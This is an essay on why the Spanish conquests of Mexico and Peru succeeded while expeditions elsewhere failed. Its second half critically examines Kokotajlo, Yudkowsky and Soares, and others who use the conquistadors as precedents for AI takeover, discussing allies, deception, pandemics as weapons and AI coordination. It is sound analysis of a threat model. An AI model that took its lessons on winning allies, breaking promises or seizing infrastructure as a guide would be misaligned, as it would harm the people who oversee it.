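Pizarro was lucky in the timing of his invasion of Peru, since five years earlier he would have faced a united empire. The Inca ruler Huayna Capac died in the mid- to late 1520s, his chosen heir died at about the same time, and two other sons, Huascar and Atahualpa, fought over the empire. Pizarro's men had visited the Inca port of Tumbes in 1528 and found an orderly town. When he returned with an army, the town was in ruins. Atahualpa's generals captured Huascar only shortly before Pizarro reached Cajamarca, so many people in the empire had just lost a war to Atahualpa, whom the Spaniards then seized. The Cañari, whom Atahualpa's troops had massacred, joined the Spaniards readily.

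Disease may have caused the Inca civil war. *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention* says that smallpox reached the Incas before the Spaniards did. But the chroniclers disagree about what killed Huayna Capac, and McCaa later co-wrote a paper doubting that it was smallpox. Whatever it was, it did not leave Atahualpa short of soldiers at Cajamarca.

### The same kind of men elsewhere

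If Spaniards won because of how they thought or communicated, they should have done about equally well wherever they went. They did not.

| Expedition | Local politics | Supplies and terrain | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortés in central Mexico, 1519–21 | A tributary empire with enemies all round it | Dense farmland, large markets, a road to a port | Capital taken |
| Pizarro in Peru, from 1532 | An empire just out of a civil war | State roads and full storehouses | Ruler taken at once; war until 1572 |
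| Montejo in Yucatán, 1527–47 | About sixteen small Maya states | Dry forest, few rivers, no gold | Two failures, then control of the north |
| Narváez in Florida, 1528 | Separate chiefdoms | Swamps, and no contact with his ships | Four survivors reached Mexico |
| De Soto in south-eastern North America, 1539–43 | Many rival chiefdoms | Hundreds of miles from any Spanish port | De Soto dead; no colony |

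Narváez ordered his ships to meet him further along the Florida coast and marched inland with about three hundred men and forty horses. He and the ships never found each other. His men took a chief hostage, as they might have done on Hispaniola, but there was no empire that would collapse without him, and nobody nearby had enough food to support them for long. They ate their horses, built boats and tried to sail to Mexico. Narváez was swept out to sea. Four of the men who had marched inland reached Spanish territory on foot eight years later.

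Poor command might explain Narváez's failure, since he had already lost to Cortés, but it does not explain the failure of Hernando de Soto, who had been one of Pizarro's captains at Cajamarca. De Soto landed in Florida with more than six hundred men and some two hundred horses, and seized chief after chief. He won his battles, including a terrible one at Mabila in what is now Alabama, but he had no capital to capture and no tribute system to take over. He died of a fever in 1542, and about half of his men reached Mexico the next year. Townsend lists de Soto's war with the Indians of Alabama among the confrontations that repeated Cortés's success, but his victories there did not lead to conquest.

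Francisco de Montejo had served briefly with Cortés and knew what had worked, but his first attempt to conquer Yucatán failed. His second broke up partly because his men heard about the gold in Peru and left. The third, led by his son, succeeded in the north after the Xiu, the ruling family of Maní, sided with the Spaniards in 1542. The Xiu were old enemies of the neighbouring Cocom, and here too the Spaniards got a foothold once they had joined a local quarrel.

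These expeditions differed in several ways at once, so we cannot tell from them which difference mattered most. Gold and food kept armies together, and central Mexico and Peru had plenty of both. But the men were similar throughout, and some served on more than one expedition, so success or failure depended mostly on the places and the people who lived there.

### This expedition or a later one

Townsend claims that the Spaniards were bound to win in the long run, not that Cortés in particular was. Restall (2016), in *Moses, Caesar, Hero, Anti-hero*, objects to any account of the conquest as an inevitable triumph. He describes a chaotic war, mainly in the years 1519 to 1521, that was as deadly for indigenous communities as for the Spaniards. Both could be right, because an outcome that is unlikely in any one attempt can be likely over many.

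Suppose that each expedition had a one in five chance of success, and that a failure did not change the next one's chances. The probability of at least one success in ten expeditions would then be 1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 89 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the Spaniards could try again from Cuba after repeated failures, whereas the Mexica would lose their city if a single expedition succeeded.

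The assumption that the chances stay the same is doubtful. The Mexica would have had time to breed horses and learn about guns, and a French or English captain might have sold them guns. Hugh Thomas has even suggested that, if Cuauhtemoc had had better luck, they might have modernised as Japan did after 1868. Townsend finds that unbelievable, and it would have been hard for a state struck by new epidemics every generation. A longer resistance, like that of the Mapuche, is easier to imagine.

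Africa's history is a reason to doubt that ships and steel were sufficient by themselves. The Portuguese were trading and raiding along the West African coast by the 1440s, but Europeans ruled little of the interior before the nineteenth century. West Africans had iron and in some regions cavalry, and malaria and yellow fever killed the newcomers. In Mexico, only the Spanish had iron and horses, and the worst disease killed Indigenous people rather than Spaniards. With these advantages, some European power would probably have dominated central Mexico within a century or so, even without any difference in intelligence or in the use of signs. Such a difference could help explain only why Cortés won when he did.

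### What is left for Cortés's diplomacy

The best story about Cortés's skill dates from the summer of 1519, when five Mexica tribute collectors arrived in a town of the Totonacs, the coastal people around Cempoala. According to Díaz, Cortés persuaded the lords to arrest them, then secretly freed two and sent them to Moctezuma with friendly messages. This made the Totonacs rebels who needed his protection and gave Moctezuma some reason to think he meant well. Cortés told the king that when the Tlaxcalans and Moctezuma's envoys each warned him against the other, he was delighted by their quarrel and thanked both in private.

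Even allowing for some boasting, Cortés acted skilfully, and this could well have affected the result. Alvarado was just as Spanish, but he provoked a war in a quiet city in one afternoon. If he had commanded from the start, the expedition might never have got out of Tlaxcala.

The people Cortés dealt with were usually already looking for an armed ally against their rivals. The Totonacs complained to him about the Mexica before he suggested anything. When Narváez landed in 1520, the lord of Cempoala took in his army too, so he was evidently willing to deal with any captain who brought enough men. Ixtlilxochitl of Texcoco had been fighting his brothers over the throne since about 1515, and in the winter of 1520–21 he used the Spaniards to gain the advantage over them. In Tlaxcala, Maxixcatzin, who had never met a European before September 1519, needed less than two months to stop a war that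 was building a rival's reputation, win back Cholula and gain a formidable ally against the Mexica.

In the spring of 1521 Maxixcatzin was dead and his heir was a boy of twelve or thirteen, which left his rival Xicotencatl the strongest man in Tlaxcala. Cortés hanged Xicotencatl for deserting the army. Hassig doubts the charge, because other allies left without punishment and Xicotencatl had supposedly gone off without his troops. He thinks Cortés was removing a possible threat, and that Chichimecateuctli, the general of Ocotelolco, may have urged him to do it. If so, it is again hard to tell whether Cortés or his Tlaxcalan allies were directing events.

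The Mexica also tried diplomacy, sending envoys to Tlaxcala after the Noche Triste to propose an alliance against the Spaniards, who were then wounded, few and living on Tlaxcalan food. Xicotencatl was in favour, but Maxixcatzin spoke against the alliance and won. Even Cortés, with all his skill, would have had trouble making the Mexica's case to people whom they had kept short of salt and cotton for decades.

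## The conquest as a precedent in arguments about AI takeover

Some writers on artificial intelligence have taken an interest in Cortés, partly because he won with armies that mostly belonged to other people. They worry about AI takeover, in which one or more AI systems gain control of the world against people's wishes. The conquest seems to show that a few strangers can start with very little and still end up in control, which would answer the common objection that an AI system would start out in a laboratory with almost no money, weapons or territory.

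### Kokotajlo's three conquerors

Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) wrote *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* for AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. He was arguing against colleagues who thought that nothing could take over the world unless it first became stronger than everyone else combined. His precedents were the Spaniards Cortés and Pizarro, and Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander who set out to seize the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean.

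| | Cortés | Pizarro | Afonso |
|---|---|---|---|
| European force | About 500 at the landing | 168 | Usually about a thousand |
| Aim | An empire | An empire | Strategic ports |
| Enemy weapons | No steel, horses or guns | No steel, horses or guns | Guns, sometimes more than his own |
| Epidemic or civil war | Smallpox, partway through | Civil war, perhaps after an epidemic | Neither |
| Local allies | Many | Many | Some, whom Kokotajlo calls crucial |

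Kokotajlo names technology as one cause, but he thinks it cannot be the whole explanation, because the Spaniards' weapons did not make them invulnerable and Afonso's enemies had cannon too. He doubts that five hundred local warriors would have taken over Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them to use it and left. He guesses that the other cause was "strategic and diplomatic cunning", which included knowing whom to befriend and when it was safe to break a promise. He attributes this cunning to experience, since the conquistadors had done this sort of thing before and the people they met had not.

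The thought experiment is a version of the swap test, but it changes too much at once. Five hundred Nahuas with Spanish equipment would also have lacked immunity to smallpox, a distant king to speak for, and the ships that kept arriving at Veracruz. If they had failed, any of these differences could have been the reason. It is also not clear that they would have failed, since five hundred Tlaxcalans with steel, horses and the support of their own state might well have beaten Tenochtitlan.

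Kokotajlo says that he is not a historian, that he relied on Wikipedia, and that a few case studies prove nothing about AI. In *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, he wrote down what he expected to learn from further reading. He gave an 80 per cent chance that the Aztecs understood Spanish weapons and tactics less well than the Spaniards understood Aztec ones. He gave a 65 per cent chance that the Aztecs were at a disadvantage in diplomatic cunning, for example because prophecies distracted them from level-headed calculation. The first prediction fits the early months of the war quite well. The second is close to Todorov's theory, and the evidence for it is much weaker.

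He later reported that three long histories had supported his view. One was apparently the joint edition of Prescott's histories of Mexico and Peru. Prescott did much to establish the picture of resourceful Europeans and helpless natives, so that book was not a very independent check.

### The quarrel over disease

Several early readers objected that Kokotajlo had neglected disease. One of them, Matthew Barnett, argued that epidemics had wrecked American societies before the Spaniards defeated them, and that technology and strategy mattered little by comparison. He repeated this point in the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah's digest of AI safety research, where he summarized the essay as an argument that a coalition of AI systems could take over much of the world without a large technological lead. In his accompanying opinion, he drew a different lesson, that pandemics can kill huge numbers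 of people and researchers should consider whether AI systems might use one as a weapon.

Kokotajlo replied that disease had not helped Afonso, and that Cortés had got a long way before smallpox arrived. He also argued that if disease removes nine tenths of an empire's strength, a force that seemed able to beat an opponent 10,000 times its size has still beaten one 1,000 times its size, which is still alarming. Barnett answered that strength falls by more than population does, because when nine people in ten die, the chain of command also collapses and little of the state is left to conquer.

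Kokotajlo was right about the timing in Mexico, and the epidemic there killed far fewer than nine people in ten. He also suggested comparing it with the Black Death, which killed a large share of Europeans but, as far as he knew, did not let small bands of outsiders take over their governments.

His arithmetic, however, uses the wrong ratio. By his own figures, Cortés had between 80,000 and 200,000 indigenous allies at the final siege, against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders, so the winning side was not outnumbered a thousand to one. For a while he limited his conclusion to times of "chaos & disruption", but he dropped this limit after more reading. He should probably have kept it, though the disruption that helped the Spaniards most was political.

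With disease set aside, Kokotajlo's reply depends heavily on Afonso, who is a weaker case than Kokotajlo suggests. The essay says Afonso had completed his plan by 1513, but that year he attacked Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea, and failed to take it. He captured Goa and Malacca, but a fleet can supply a fortified port far more easily than an inland empire, so his success is less useful as evidence of how a few people might come to rule millions.

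### Magic sticks and other lessons

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, long-standing critics of AI development, use the Aztecs differently. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2025) argues that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, would destroy humanity. One chapter opens with an Aztec warrior watching a large Spanish boat approach. The warrior wonders whether the strangers might have a stick that kills whoever they point it at, and a companion dismisses this as fantasy. The Spanish advantage in this scene is purely technological. The scene illustrates that people cannot list in advance the weapons of an opponent who knows more about the world than they do.

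As history, the parable overstates the importance of guns. Few of Cortés's men had them, and the Mexica soon learned to take cover. Moctezuma had more trouble foreseeing how many more Spaniards would come and what they would do to the country. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that a superintelligence would keep inventing weapons faster than people could adapt to them. That may be true, but the conquest is no evidence for it, because Cortés's men had not invented their weapons and could not invent new ones during the war.

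*The end is nigh*, The Spectator's review of the book, points out that sceptics in the book's stories scoff at a wiser, more alarmed character shortly before dying horribly. Readers already know about guns, so the Aztec sceptic is certain to look wrong to them. The parable shows that a confident sceptic can be wrong, but it doesn't help anyone judge which unfamiliar dangers are real.

*Stuxnet, not Skynet*, an essay on how AI might disempower humanity, cites Kokotajlo and says that the conquistadors did nothing "magical". It emphasises ordinary methods rather than unimaginable ones, which is almost the opposite of the lesson about sticks.

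*Precedents for the Unprecedented*, a collection of historical analogies for the risks of superintelligence, uses the British colonisation of Australia instead. It first says that humans dominate stronger animals because we are more intelligent, and that superintelligence would put us on the losing side of the same pattern. It then describes the British settlers' advantage as technological and organisational. Only the comparison with animals involves a gap in intelligence, but a reader could easily assume that the settlers were also more intelligent than the people they colonised.

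The closest thing to a claim of cognitive superiority appears in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, in the discussion of a June 2020 talk by Kokotajlo. One participant suggested that the Spaniards had shown the Incas "a weak kind of cognitive uncontainability", meaning that they could do things the Incas could not conceive of, such as inviting an emperor to talk and then kidnapping him. Another replied that the Incas understood deception perfectly well. This participant preferred Kokotajlo's explanation that the Spaniards had more experience of meeting foreign peoples, which most of the historical evidence also supports.

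### From conquistadors to machines

Kokotajlo's inference goes roughly like this:

1. Small groups of Europeans took control of regions far larger and richer than themselves.
2. They had only a modest advantage in technology and cunning.
3. Their cunning came from experience, but greater intelligence could serve the same purpose.
4. An AI system with a modest advantage over people could therefore take over too.

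The first step correctly describes who ended up ruling, but not who did the fighting. Spanish control also took decades to establish, helped by settlers, officials and further epidemics. Kokotajlo describes the expeditions as non-state groups conquering states, although he allows that claiming to represent a powerful state may have been crucial at first. Spain still mattered after the victory. Without its ships and courts, a few hundred Spaniards among so many armed Tlaxcalans might have remained one faction among several.

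Whether the Spaniards' advantage was modest depends on the comparison. Europe and Asia had long had horses and steel, but Mexico had neither. At the talk, a questioner suggested that armour the enemy cannot pierce is in a sense a "god-like power". Kokotajlo answered that many Spaniards gave up their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, and that they were nearly wiped out several times. Perhaps their equipment made a few hundred of them worth recruiting but was not enough for them to win alone.

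The third step goes beyond the evidence. Kokotajlo grants that no AI system would have experience of taking over the world, but suggests that "perhaps an intelligence advantage would give it the same benefits". It might, but the conquest is not evidence of this, because nobody has established that the Spaniards were more intelligent than their opponents. The closest evidence is that Cortés succeeded where two other Spaniards, Narváez and Alvarado, failed. If he succeeded because he was more able, then ability can matter a good deal between commanders with similar tools. But these are only a few cases, and luck played a part in them.

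Kokotajlo adds that if the conquistadors had no advantage in cunning, his conclusion becomes stronger, since they won without it. This follows only if nothing else explains their success. If they won because Mexican states were already enemies of one another and Spanish ships kept arriving, an AI system would need some equivalent of both.

The conquest is still decent evidence for the narrower claim that outsiders with better tools, more relevant experience, useful information and local allies can bring down a much larger state. This counts against the view Kokotajlo set out to rebut, because the Spaniards never had more power than the rest of Mexico combined. He also suggested that better information may have protected Japan when it was the weaker side. Dutch traders warned its government about Commodore Perry's American fleet before the fleet arrived in 1853, and Japan kept its independence,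 though the government fell within fifteen years. Kokotajlo allows that Japanese unity, or less greedy visitors, may have mattered more.

### Counting the failures

Kokotajlo denies that he picked his cases to fit. He started with Cortés and Pizarro, predicted that there would be other conquerors like them, and found Afonso after about twenty minutes of searching. But a search for successful conquerors cannot show how many failed. When asked about failures at the talk, he guessed that half a dozen to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. De Soto and Montejo failed too, but they do not fit this description, because both encountered many people and fought them.

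He recommends *Conquest of the Incas* (2025), an essay on Pizarro by the blogger Matt Lakeman, who finds the story as "insane, exciting, ridiculous, and fascinating" as that of Cortés. Such stories attract readers because the victories seem so unlikely, so the famous conquests are a poor sample of what usually happened.

Kokotajlo concludes that such takeovers are "occasionally possible", and one genuine case would be enough to support that. Estimating how likely they are would also require looking at the failures and judging which places the modern world resembles. The modern world has about two hundred governments and, like Yucatán, no single ruler to seize. But it also depends on shared computer networks and supply chains, which an intruder might take over much as the Spaniards took over Inca roads and storehouses.

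### A wider gap, or no gap at all

Doubts about the precedent do not make AI takeover unlikely. *Book Review* quotes a passage from Yudkowsky and Soares's book that defines superintelligence as a mind "much more capable than any human" at nearly every kind of prediction and planning. That gap would be wider than any between human groups, so the conquest, a war between people of similar intelligence, neither supports nor refutes the claim that a superintelligence would win.

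Other arguments that AI could take over do not depend on superior intelligence. In the Cold Takes essay *AI could defeat all of us combined*, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems no smarter than people could win if they quickly came to rival humanity in numbers and resources. The conquest offers little support for this argument either, because there were few Spaniards.

### Allies who can change their minds

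In his talk, Kokotajlo described military takeover as a diplomatic process of persuading people to obey. The newcomer wins a small fight, gains allies and uses them in the next one. His essay imagines a war between two groups of people, one of which has AI advisers who somehow end up in charge. Such a war could make takeover easier, because an AI system would need to win over only one faction, and it might find help easily. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an AI account on the social network X that asked for money to rent its own server. The investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in Bitcoin, and when they wrote, its cryptocurrency was worth about $51 million on paper.

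Depending on allies can also make takeover harder. In the summer of 1520, Tlaxcala could have defeated Cortés by accepting the Mexica's offer of an alliance. An AI system that needs people to run its power stations would be similarly vulnerable, at least until it could do without them. The Spaniards never reached that point. They relied on indigenous farmers and lords for generations, which gave them some reason to bargain. A system with enough robots would have no such reason, so the precedent may be too reassuring in this respect.

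The Tlaxcalans also could not have known how Spain would rule. People today can read about the dangers of AI, which ought to make them more careful about whom they help. But Maxixcatzin had seen how dangerous the Spaniards were, and he still preferred them to the Mexica. Governments or companies afraid of a rival might make a similar choice.

People might be able to resist an AI takeover by exploiting divisions among AI systems. Kokotajlo finds it astonishing that the conquistadors won while fighting one another, and asks why no local ruler played them off against each other. Some may have tried, including Moctezuma and the lord of Cempoala. But the Spanish factions disagreed only about who should profit from the conquest, so Narváez's beaten men could join Cortés and still hope to get rich. Rival AI systems might have no such common interest. In Yudkowsky and Soares's scenario, one AI system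 gets well ahead of the others. *Book Review* considers this a difficult step, because the story would look different if that system faced rivals of similar ability. Kokotajlo expects AI systems to coordinate well even while they compete.
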